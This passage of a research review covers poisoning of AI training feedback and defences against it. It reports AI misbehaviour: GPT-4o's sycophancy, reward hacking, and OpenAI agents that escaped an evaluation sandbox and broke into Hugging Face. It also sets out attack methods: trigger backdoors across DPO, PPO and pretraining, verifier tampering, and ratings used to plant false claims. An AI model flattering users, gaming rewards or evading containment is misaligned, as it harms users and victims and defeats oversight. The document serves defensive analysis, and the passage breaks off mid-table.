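Sanderson and colleagues treat the third and fourth rows as equal budgets of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 preference pairs, the attack on DPO alone needed about 640 poisoned pairs. The attack on both stages needed about 425 pairs and 22 refusal examples, about 30% fewer poisoned examples in total, and succeeded slightly more often.

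The PPO results are stronger evidence that the backdoor survived, because poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, while poisoning both worked on the larger models. The poisoned refusals probably teach the model to give harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then reinforces those answers. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, are unclear because the text describes it as entirely resistant, but a caption attributes to it results in which the combined attack largely succeeds. In either pipeline, a developer who tested each source of poison separately could underestimate the danger of the two together.

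These combined attacks use the same trigger at both stages, so they require a single attacker or several who coordinate. Sanderson and colleagues also tested independent attackers with different triggers on Llama-3 8B, and these attackers gained little from each other's work. After DPO, a clean reward model's average scores were 1.14 for ordinary responses, 0.44 for responses to the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 for responses to the DPO trigger. With PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the reward model's trigger had almost none.

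Adding a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO largely suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor, and poisoning 5% of the data for PPO's reward model did not revive it. A backdoor introduced during DPO survived PPO much better.

### Poison that survives from pre-training

An attacker who can publish web pages but cannot reach the preference data has to rely on poisoning the pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

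One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
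|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. A result of 92.7% could correspond to an average success rate of about 8% per attempt. Even that rate is serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

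DPO had nearly eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor, but it had almost no effect here. Both teams used Anthropic's harmlessness preferences, so the difference probably comes from the behaviour each backdoor triggers. Those preferences train a model to refuse harmful requests, which counteracts a backdoor that makes it comply. They have little bearing on which command the model runs when a certain file path appears. Feedback training is therefore an unreliable defence against behaviour that the feedback does not cover, although MITRE lists it as a mitigation.

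The attack's success also depended on how the poisoned documents were written. The results in the table come from documents that state the link between trigger and command as a fact, in the style of technical notes or forum answers. Documents that instead showed an assistant carrying out the command reached only 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the rare string after all the training. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model comes to believe the stated fact, and that clean training teaches it to use tools without correcting that belief.

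Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path trigger, the final rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates with the rare string, using only one training run per rate. With 0.0005% of the text poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, also reports that triggers for switching language worked after pre-training on trillions of tokens, but this result does not cover later alignment.

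### Rewards that a program calculates

The last stage of Hu and colleagues' pipeline was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checked the agent's work and nobody supplied preferences. A common algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. Sanderson and colleagues consider GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning because it has no preference labels to corrupt. An attacker may still be able to tamper with the prompts, the answers or the checking program.

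An attacker may need to change only the prompts. *Backdoors in RLVR* reports planting a jailbreak trigger this way with just 200 poisoned samples and little effect on the model's training performance. An attacker can also poison the answers if untrusted computers generate them. Sanderson and colleagues cite work by Blagoev and colleagues that poisoned GRPO in this way, but exclude the case from their own threat model.

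Research on faulty checkers indicates what an attacker could gain by altering one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes seven deliberately degraded checkers for tasks that involve applying a written policy. One lacked a single rule and gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 test situations. The study involved no attacker, but anyone able to edit a checker could delete a rule.

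Methods for dealing with unreliable checkers may not stop such an attacker. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat errors as random, with a rate $\rho_0$ for accepting wrong answers and $\rho_1$ for rejecting right ones. If the true reward $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average recorded reward is

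$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R] = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R$$

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers ($\rho_0$) and rejects 20% of right ones ($\rho_1$), right answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. A developer who knows these error rates can correct for them. But an attacker would choose which errors the checker makes. She might make it accept every answer that contains a certain phrase. If one wrong answer in a thousand contains the phrase, $\rho_0$ rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, but those wrong answers always earn the full reward.

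*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes correcting training with audits that check whether a sample of the model's responses is actually right. An audit could expose the phrase, but if it covered 500 randomly selected wrong answers, there would be a 61% chance that none of them contained it.

No single NIST capability covers all attacks on automatic rewards. An attacker who poisons prompts has training data control, but one who edits the checker may not change any training data. The closest capability for editing the checker is source code control, which NIST's current list for generative AI no longer includes.

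## User ratings, reward hacking and the line between attack and failure

Editing a checking program so that it accepts wrong answers is plainly an attack, but a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is much harder to judge. The user may like the answer, may have clicked without reading it, or may want to change what the model tells everybody else. NIST's taxonomy covers only the last case because it excludes unintentional mistakes, but a model trains on all of these ratings in the same way.

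### Why ratings do not reveal motives

Suppose that a chatbot often tells users their business plans are brilliant, and that 1,000 people rate such answers. A share $s$ of the raters are sincere and approve with probability $p$. A share $c$ are careless and click at random, and a share $h$ are hostile and always approve. The expected share of thumbs-up ratings is then

$$u = s\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}c + h$$

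With 850 sincere raters who approve 62.4% of the time and 150 careless ones, the overall approval rate $u$ is 60.5%. It is also 60.5% with 800 sincere raters who approve 60% of the time, 150 careless ones and 50 hostile ones. The developer sees $u$, but not how many raters are sincere, careless or hostile, or how often the sincere ones approve. A reward model trained on either set of ratings learns the same thing about flattery.

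Careless raters also do harm by pulling every approval rate towards 50%, which makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unreliable feedback of this kind can degrade a reward model even when no attacker is involved.

Besides the rating totals, a developer usually has records such as the age of each account, the time of each rating and the prompt that came before it. These records can show that ratings were coordinated, but they are weaker evidence of hostility, because either a company's marketing department or its fans could have organised them. A threat model has to state who the attacker is and what they want, and ratings don't include that information.

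### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

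The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes to how the model used user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

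Giving user ratings more weight in the reward can make a model flatter more often, even if every rating is honest and the ratings don't change. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and the ratings. The primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7, the candid answer leads by $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.25$. If its weight falls to 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model that gives either answer equally often, the optimal model gives the candid answer about 12 times as often as the flattering one in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

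OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, none of its deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it used some of the same information. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval will tend to pass. The result does suggest that the ratings were sincere, since people who tried the model evidently enjoyed it.

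Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions an attacker. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good outage postmortem for "an AI personality bug". OpenAI did treat the episode as a failure of this kind, but its evidence about the causes is limited. It called its findings an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not report results from training the same model without the user ratings, so the ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

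### Planting a claim with prompts and ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who rates answers to change what the model tells other people. With an ordinary user account, she can write prompts and rate the model's answers, but she cannot write the answers herself or directly access the training data or the software.

An attacker who rates a model's answers can reward only what the model already produces. Hillel and colleagues get round this limit with prompts that ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker approves the false statement when it appears and marks down the true one. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the false statement to people who ask ordinary questions about the subject.

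Random choice helps because a rating needs something to work on. Suppose the model produces the false statement with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. The attacker has a chance to approve the false statement in a share $p$ of her attempts. Each approval pushes up the log-odds of that statement by an amount proportional to $1-p$, since there is little left to gain once the model nearly always produces it. The average push per attempt is proportional to

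$$p\,(1-p)$$

which is largest at 50%. At 1% it is about 25 times smaller. In tests of this step alone, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that a stronger model would follow such prompts, and did not train it.

They trained mainly with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it needs no pairs. Its loss is

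$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down, $r_\theta$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since training began, and $z_0$ measures how much the model as a whole has changed. The rater affects the formula only through $f$, so a dishonest thumbs-up has the same effect as a sincere one on the same answer.

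In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. They tested three kinds of content: an imaginary animal, false financial news and code that skips a security check. For multiple-choice questions, the model chose between a correct answer and the attacker's.

| Planted content | Attacker's answer chosen, before | Attacker's answer chosen, after | Open questions |
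|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animal | 5% | 51%, or 65% if the attack prompts also included the target question | No lasting effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No lasting effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The last column matters most, because people rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. When asked open questions about the animal or the news, the trained model answered as it would have before the training. In a preliminary run in which half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false content appeared in only 16% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that more poisoning would close the gap, but they have not shown this.

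The code result is more worrying because the model could already write insecure code, and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues conclude that strengthening an existing behaviour is easier than replacing a fact. Sycophancy also fits this pattern, since every chat model can flatter.

They also tested an attacker who could insert any answer she liked, to find out whether preference training could plant facts at all. With the same share of poisoned data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. The ordinary user's weak results on open questions therefore come from her limited access, a limit that a dishonest data supplier would not face. The model's general ability, measured with a short version of a standard knowledge test, barely changed in either case.

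Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with a third of the time without any poison. This extends Souly and colleagues' finding about the absolute number of poisoned examples to ratings, at least for multiple-choice questions and a model with that baseline.

The attack was much weaker with DPO than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. With DPO, they report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

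It is unclear how far this applies to a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues simulated the user's interactions and put them straight into a small training set, whereas a company would choose from far more ratings, might filter them and might first use them to fit a reward model. But one person could supply 200 examples, and OpenAI's cap for InstructGPT, 200 prompts per account, would have let them do so from a single account.

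The experiments also weaken the distinction between controlling labels and controlling text, which works well for paid annotators. A chatbot user writes the prompt, which can largely dictate the answer. If a capable model follows instructions closely, a user who controls prompts and ratings nearly controls the text. Dictating answers this way leaves evidence, because requests to choose between a true and a false statement look odd in a log. The users who agree to mark down accurate vaccine answers don't leave this evidence, because they ask ordinary questions.

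### Reward hacking with and without an attacker

The sycophantic GPT-4o scored well with users in a way that OpenAI did not intend, so it fits the usual definition of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues made the idea precise, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains: a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. In symbols, there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

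$$\tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

where $\tilde{J}$ is the average reward that training measures and $J$ is the average of the reward the designers really care about. Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

The mismatch can arise at different points. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites language models whose text scored very highly with their reward model but was disliked by human raters, because the reward model inaccurately predicted the raters' preferences. In the GPT-4o case, the raters liked the answers, and the error was treating their approval as a measure of what was good for them. Collecting more ratings from the same users would help with the first problem but not the second.

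The definition of reward hacking applies however the measured reward came to be wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early discussion of the problem, warned that a learned reward function may have extremely high values along at least one dimension. Poisoning lets an attacker choose that dimension. RankPoison was both an attack and a case of reward hacking, because its flipped labels caused longer responses to be rewarded and the model exploited that reward exactly as it would have exploited an accidental one.

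### Microsoft's two lists and their successors

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) draws the line between attack and failure by intent most explicitly. Microsoft developed the scheme with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, after inconsistent terms had limited the usefulness of earlier research, according to Microsoft's *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019). The scheme's list of intentional failures includes poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates training to get the result she wants. Reward hacking is the first entry in a separate list of unintended failures, and the scheme attributes it to a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one.

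A poisoned preference dataset creates that mismatch, so the two entries describe successive steps of one process. An engineer who notices that a model has learned to pad its answers would start with the second list and turn to the first only if she already suspected the annotators.

Microsoft's list of attacks also records whether each attack violates the traditional idea of access or authorisation. It classes exploiting a flaw in a software library as a violation, but not poisoning. This matters because a security team that looks for break-ins will find none in an attack like the one Hillel and colleagues describe, where the attacker uses her own account, asks permitted questions and presses a button that the company provided.

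Later schemes kept this separation. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recounts that in 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations turned the security failures into a threat matrix that became ATLAS. The project covered only the security failures, which helps to explain why reward hacking is hard to place in ATLAS. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites Microsoft's scheme and also gives reward hacking as an example of an unintentional failure rather than an attack.

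Research on RLHF tends to group the problems differently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) lists malicious annotators together with annotators who make honest errors, sorting problems by where they enter the process. This grouping is useful for designers of feedback processes, who have to plan for every kind of bad label, but it does not help them decide which cases to treat as attacks.

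In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, distinguishes intentional failures such as data poisoning from unintentional ones such as data drift, but its slides put both under the heading "AI Incident". A company can then use one procedure to receive reports of either kind and decide later whether a failure was intentional.

### What counts as an incident in 2026

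The US government has been working on similar definitions for incident response. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026). The first, AI under attack, includes data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. The second is misuse or malfunction, and the examples of malfunction include reward hacking and sycophancy.

Raunak and Cihon divide incidents by whether the AI is the object of the harm or the subject. Their categories overlap with Microsoft's, which depend on intent, but the second also includes criminals who use a model to help build a biological weapon. Intent decides only some cases, including those that involve feedback. Raters who push a model towards flattery on purpose are attacking it, but if they simply enjoy flattery, they have contributed to a malfunction.

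The working definition of an attack requires that somebody jeopardise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". Users who submit false ratings may be breaking the terms of service, but they have permission to rate. Data poisoning is on the list of examples, so Raunak and Cihon presumably meant to cover such users. A company that preferred not to report a campaign of false ratings could still argue that the campaign fell outside the definition.

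NIST summarised the workshop in Internal Report 8621 and plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It has set no deadlines. If both parts appear, a developer who finds suspicious user ratings will have to choose one part or follow both until the cause is clear.

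On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The practices use the term "super intelligence" (SI), which, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order requires agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". They introduce the term "SI control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

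The key word in the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. According to the National Law Review, the agencies treat actions produced by prompt injection or by an intentionally backdoored model as instructed. In those cases someone did direct the agent, even if it was an adversary rather than the operator.

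Take an agent that switches off a monitoring program so that it can finish a job faster. The same action could have four different histories:

- A web page told the agent to do it. This is prompt injection, so the action was instructed.
- A supplier had planted a trigger in the preference pairs, and the trigger appeared. This is a backdoor, so the action was again instructed.
- Sincere raters had rewarded fast results and never noticed the skipped safeguards. Nobody directed the action, so this is a control incident.
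- Hostile raters had rewarded the same shortcuts on purpose, without any trigger. An adversary caused the habit but directed no particular action, and the definition as reported does not settle the case.

The fourth history is ordinary preference poisoning. Classifying it as instructed would keep all attacks in one category, but would stretch "instructed" to cover any lasting influence on a model's behavior. If it were classified as uninstructed, a deliberate attack would fall into a category meant for agents that depart from their mandate on their own.

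The four histories may also leave identical logs of what the agent did. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises in Arabic a related objection from a specialist at BeyondTrust, which sells identity management products and sponsored the article in which he made it. He argued that investigators usually don't know an agent's intent when an incident happens, but they do have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. The point about timing holds despite the company's commercial interest.

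The agencies ask organisations to preserve evidence. The National Law Review's summary lists model weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments, logs and rejected tool calls. It does not mention the ratings or preference pairs the agent was trained on, and without them an investigator could hardly tell the third history from the fourth. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop stressed detailed records of data sources, which comes closer to meeting this need.

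In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga criticises the definition for leaving out injected and backdoored agents. He argues that when an agent breaks into a system, the event is an intrusion for the system's owner and should be reported as one. His company also has a commercial interest in the subject. The agencies partly agree, recognising that a control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident for a third party.

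### When the system under test is the attacker

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is an example of that overlap. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Lebanon24, drawing on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, they did this to get solutions to problems they could not solve, and OpenAI researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.

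When the agents broke into someone else's computers, they were reward hacking, because copied solutions would have earned them credit for work they had not done. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, which exploits errors in the reward, from reward tampering, which bypasses or changes the process that produces it. Tampering includes interfering with the feedback for a reward model. Copying solutions is closer to gaming, because it doesn't change the scoring process.

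In attack taxonomies, the attacker is someone outside the model: an annotator, a supplier or a user. In this case, the model was the attacker, the evaluation was one target, and an uninvolved company was the victim.

| Case | Microsoft's 2019 scheme | Raunak and Cihon's categories | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reward GPT-4o's flattery | Unintended: reward hacking | Malfunction: sycophancy | Outside: no agent broke through a control |
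| A user's ratings plant a false claim | Intentional: poisoning | AI under attack: data poisoning | Outside: the model only repeats the claim |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Unintended: reward hacking | Malfunction, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face | Control incident |

### Intent for the response, mechanism for the repair

To deter attackers, a developer needs to know whether people intend harm. It can close a hostile user's accounts, end a supplier's contract or go to the police. Doing the same to sincere users would be unfair, and the developer would lose information because people who fear punishment for unusual opinions will stop sharing them.

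Hostile raters also adapt to corrections. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users who like flattery had no reason to change how they rated, but an attacker who learned of the change could return to the same conversations for weeks to look satisfied. If a correction works on past ratings, that is therefore good evidence that it will work against an honest bias, but much weaker evidence that it will work against an attack. An attack also needs a different investigation, since the attacker may have poisoned other datasets or other companies' models. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* similarly argues that incidents involving agents may need different investigations when their causes differ, even if the visible results look alike.

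The motive behind the ratings, however, often makes no difference to how the model is repaired. Returning to an earlier version removes the effects of all the ratings collected since. Reducing the weight of user ratings limits both the flattery that sincere ratings encourage and the false claims that attackers plant. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a review of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, classifies reward hacking by what went wrong rather than by intent. The developer should revise a faulty reward, such as ratings that favour flattery, and close any gap in the environment, such as an evaluation's route to the internet. The review concedes that the boundary between the two kinds of fault is fuzzy.

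The right repair for bad ratings depends on how concentrated they are among users, which is easily confused with intent. The ratings that favoured a sycophantic GPT-4o presumably came from a great many accounts, so deleting a few users' data would have achieved nothing. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the bad ratings come from one account, and deleting its data before the next round of training would remove the poison. A sincere enthusiast who approves 200 answers about his favourite conspiracy theory creates the same problem as a hostile user and needs the same remedy.

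The October practices also include a rule for recovering from incidents during training, which applies whatever the motive. Recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. A developer that only penalised the flattering answers its monitors caught could break the second part, because the model might learn to flatter in ways the monitors miss.

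The mechanism of an incident also tends to become clear before the intent. OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that GPT-4o was misbehaving, changed its system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday. It was still working out the causes when it published its second account on 2 May. An incident record with separate fields for mechanism and intent would allow for this, since the intent field could stay "unknown" until there is evidence to fill it.

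## From attack class to threat model and defence

Incident records classify past attacks. Developers can use the same categories before training starts to identify who might corrupt the feedback and decide which controls to fund first. They also need figures that no taxonomy supplies, such as how many labels each person handles and how many of those labels are relevant to the attacker's goal.

### Four attackers on one pipeline

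A hypothetical developer is training a chat assistant with RLHF. A data vendor supplies 100,000 prompts and recruits 200 annotators. The developer's model writes two responses to each prompt, and each annotator compares 500 pairs, so every pair gets one label. Another company's platform fits the reward model and runs the reinforcement learning. After release, users rate the assistant's answers, and the developer adds their ratings to the next round of training.

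| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Class | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Praise for one phone maker | Labels on 500 pairs | Her own batch | Data poisoning by label flipping | Check identities and assign pairs at random |
| Data vendor | A secret word that unlocks refused requests | All prompts, and labels before delivery | The whole dataset | Backdoor poisoning | Buy prompts and labels from separate firms |
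| Training platform | A bias on one topic | Data, code and model | Everything | Data or model poisoning through the supply chain | Fit a second reward model in-house and compare scores |
| Outside user | Fewer accurate answers about vaccines | Prompts and ratings on his own account | The assistant's public behaviour | Data poisoning | Cap ratings per account and watch volumes by topic |

One annotator controls 0.5% of the labels, and ten who collude control 5%. The ten may be one person with ten accounts, so the identity check comes first.

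We can learn little about the phone maker from the share of all labels, though. Suppose that in one pair in a hundred, exactly one response contains praise for the company, and that honest annotators choose that response half the time. The dataset then contains 1,000 relevant pairs, and each annotator sees about five.

| | One annotator | Ten in collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Labels they control | 500 | 5,000 |
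| Relevant pairs they see | 5 | 50 |
| Honest labels they reverse, on average | 2.5 | 25 |
| Relevant pairs in which praise wins | 50.25% | 52.5% |
| Odds of praise after training, with $\beta$ at 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The last row assumes that the reward model scores all such praise alike and that training reaches the exact optimum. On those assumptions, the developer could tolerate one dishonest annotator but not ten, so controls against collusion deserve most of the budget. The result would be different for a rarer topic: if only 100 pairs mentioned the company and the vendor happened to send 50 of them to one person, she would have as much influence on that topic as half the workforce. Random assignment prevents this at almost no cost.

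### Why published poisoning rates are not thresholds

The poisoning rates at which attacks worked in experiments are not comparable with 0.5% or 5%, because the attackers in those experiments had access that the people in this pipeline lack.

| Published result | Annotators with that share here | What those annotators would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: 0.3% of labels promote one response | 1 | A view of the whole dataset, and many near-copies of the target |
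| Pathmanathan and colleagues: 0.5% of pairs, well chosen, plant a backdoor under DPO | 1 | Control of the prompts, the whole dataset and a clean model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: 4–5% of pairs, chosen at random, do the same | 8–10 | Control of the prompts |
| Wang and colleagues: 5% of labels make answers longer | 10 | A choice among all the pairs |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: 25% of labels, well chosen, cause general harm without a trigger | 50 | The whole dataset and a clean model |

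The vendor has nearly everything in the last column, so the same figures give more reason to worry about the vendor than about the annotators.

Published rates also depend on which rates the researchers tried. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested 0.1% and 0.5% but nothing in between. With well-chosen pairs, the backdoor was weak at the lower rate and clear at the higher one, so the attack may start to work anywhere between about 40 and 210 pairs. One annotator's batch of 500 is larger than that. If backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples instead of their share, as experiments on other training stages suggest, her small share of the data doesn't protect the model, although her lack of control over the prompts does.

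A poisoning rate at which an attack failed is no safer as a guide, because a better attack might succeed at the same rate. The developer would learn more by simulating the attackers in the threat model. The developer can copy the dataset, pick ten annotators at random, relabel their batches as colluders would, and refit the reward model. The developer then measures the reward gap on prompts about phones and compares it with the variation between several refits on the original data. The taxonomy supplies settings for these simulations, with one simulation for each combination of goal, access and knowledge. If the simulations show no effect, that result covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate.

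### Limiting who can change what

Access control and provenance records protect data from people who aren't authorised to change it. If each annotator's software signs her labels as she submits them, the vendor cannot reverse a label before delivery without breaking the signature. NIST recommends controls of this kind against targeted poisoning, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against". They don't protect against a false label that the annotator signed herself, or against a training platform that checks the signatures and then trains on a different copy. The table therefore includes a second reward model, which the developer fits in-house. If the platform had flipped labels on one topic, its reward model's scores would differ from the in-house model's mainly on that topic, although random variation between training runs could hide a small difference.

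Access rules can also force the attacker into a weaker attack. An attacker who doesn't control the prompts cannot plant a trigger and needs far more poisoned pairs (25% in the table above), which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical. They conclude that developers should protect prompts and check them for tampering when collecting preferences. In this pipeline, the rule would bar anyone from labelling a pair whose prompt they wrote or edited. An attacker would then need about fifty annotators instead of about ten. The rule would not affect the phone annotator, who was not trying to edit anything.

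Provenance helps again after an attack comes to light. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces misbehaviour in the deployed model back to the training samples responsible. With a record of who made each label, the developer could delete one suspect's 500 labels and refit the reward model. Finding ten colluders among 200 people by trial and error is infeasible, because there are more than $10^{16}$ possible groups of ten. The developer would need other clues, such as shared devices, payment accounts or recruiters, and should decide which of these to record before collecting the data.

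### Repeated labels and annotator audits

Wu and colleagues recommend having many people judge each pair and taking the majority vote. This assumes that honest annotators outnumber dishonest ones on most pairs and largely agree with one another.

How much majority voting helps depends on how often honest annotators agree. Suppose three people judge each pair and the budget stays at 100,000 labels, which now cover 33,333 pairs. A dishonest annotator who labels 500 of those pairs (1.5%) decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. If honest annotators disagree 27.4% of the time, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, she decides about 137 pairs. That is 0.41% of the dataset, only slightly less than the 0.5% she controlled with one label per pair. Ten colluders would decide 4.4% instead of 5%.

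Repeated labelling works much better when honest annotators mostly agree. If 98% of them would pick the same response, two of them disagree only about 4% of the time, and her share drops to 0.06%. Repeated labelling is therefore a good defence for comparisons between an obviously harmful response and a harmless one, but it does little for matters of taste, such as praise for a phone, where nearly every vote can be decisive.

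An audit checks the annotator's whole record instead. The simplest version includes test questions with known answers. An annotator who clicks at random has about a 0.2% chance of getting at least 20 out of 25 right, so the test efficiently removes careless annotators. The phone annotator passes it because she answers honestly about everything else.

The developer can also compare each annotator's labels with a second opinion on the same pairs. In a simple model where any two honest annotators agree 72.6% of the time, an annotator who reverses all her labels agrees only 27.4% of the time and is easy to spot, but one who reverses 5% of them still agrees 70.3% of the time. Over 500 pairs, chance moves an honest annotator's rate up or down by about 2 percentage points, so about 25 of the 199 honest annotators would score that low or lower.

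An audit limited to one topic has too little data on each annotator. The phone annotator prefers praise in all five of her relevant pairs, but an honest annotator has a 1 in 32 chance of doing the same, so about six honest annotators would show the same pattern. The ten colluders' 50 pairs taken together would be overwhelming evidence, since an honest group would almost never favour praise in every one. But the developer could see this only after guessing both the topic and which ten people to group together.

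Audits also conflict with another of Wu and colleagues' recommendations, to collect data from many annotators who each label a small fraction. With 2,000 annotators instead of 200, one person would control only 0.05% of the labels. But each annotator's record would contain only 50 comparisons, chance variation in agreement would grow to about 6 percentage points, and extra fake accounts would be harder to notice. Spreading the work widely suits a developer who can verify identities, but a smaller group with longer records may be safer for one who can't.

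### Filtering out unusual comparisons

Filters assume that poisoned comparisons look different from honest ones, or that a trained model finds them harder to fit. Most were developed for classifiers. Wu and colleagues tested four against their promotion and demotion attacks:

- a spectral filter, which removes items that stand out along the main direction of variation in a model's internal representations;
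- Meta-Sift, a method for sifting clean data out of a poisoned set;
- a loss filter, which trains a model, removes the pairs with the highest loss and trains again;
- ALIBI, which uses differential privacy (explained below) to limit the influence of any one label, followed by a statistical correction.

The loss filter had an unrealistic advantage because it removed 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker was allowed to flip, and a real developer would not know the attacker's limit. The researchers left Meta-Sift out of the language model test because its repeated training was impractical at that scale.

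| Setting | Spectral filter | Loss filter | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
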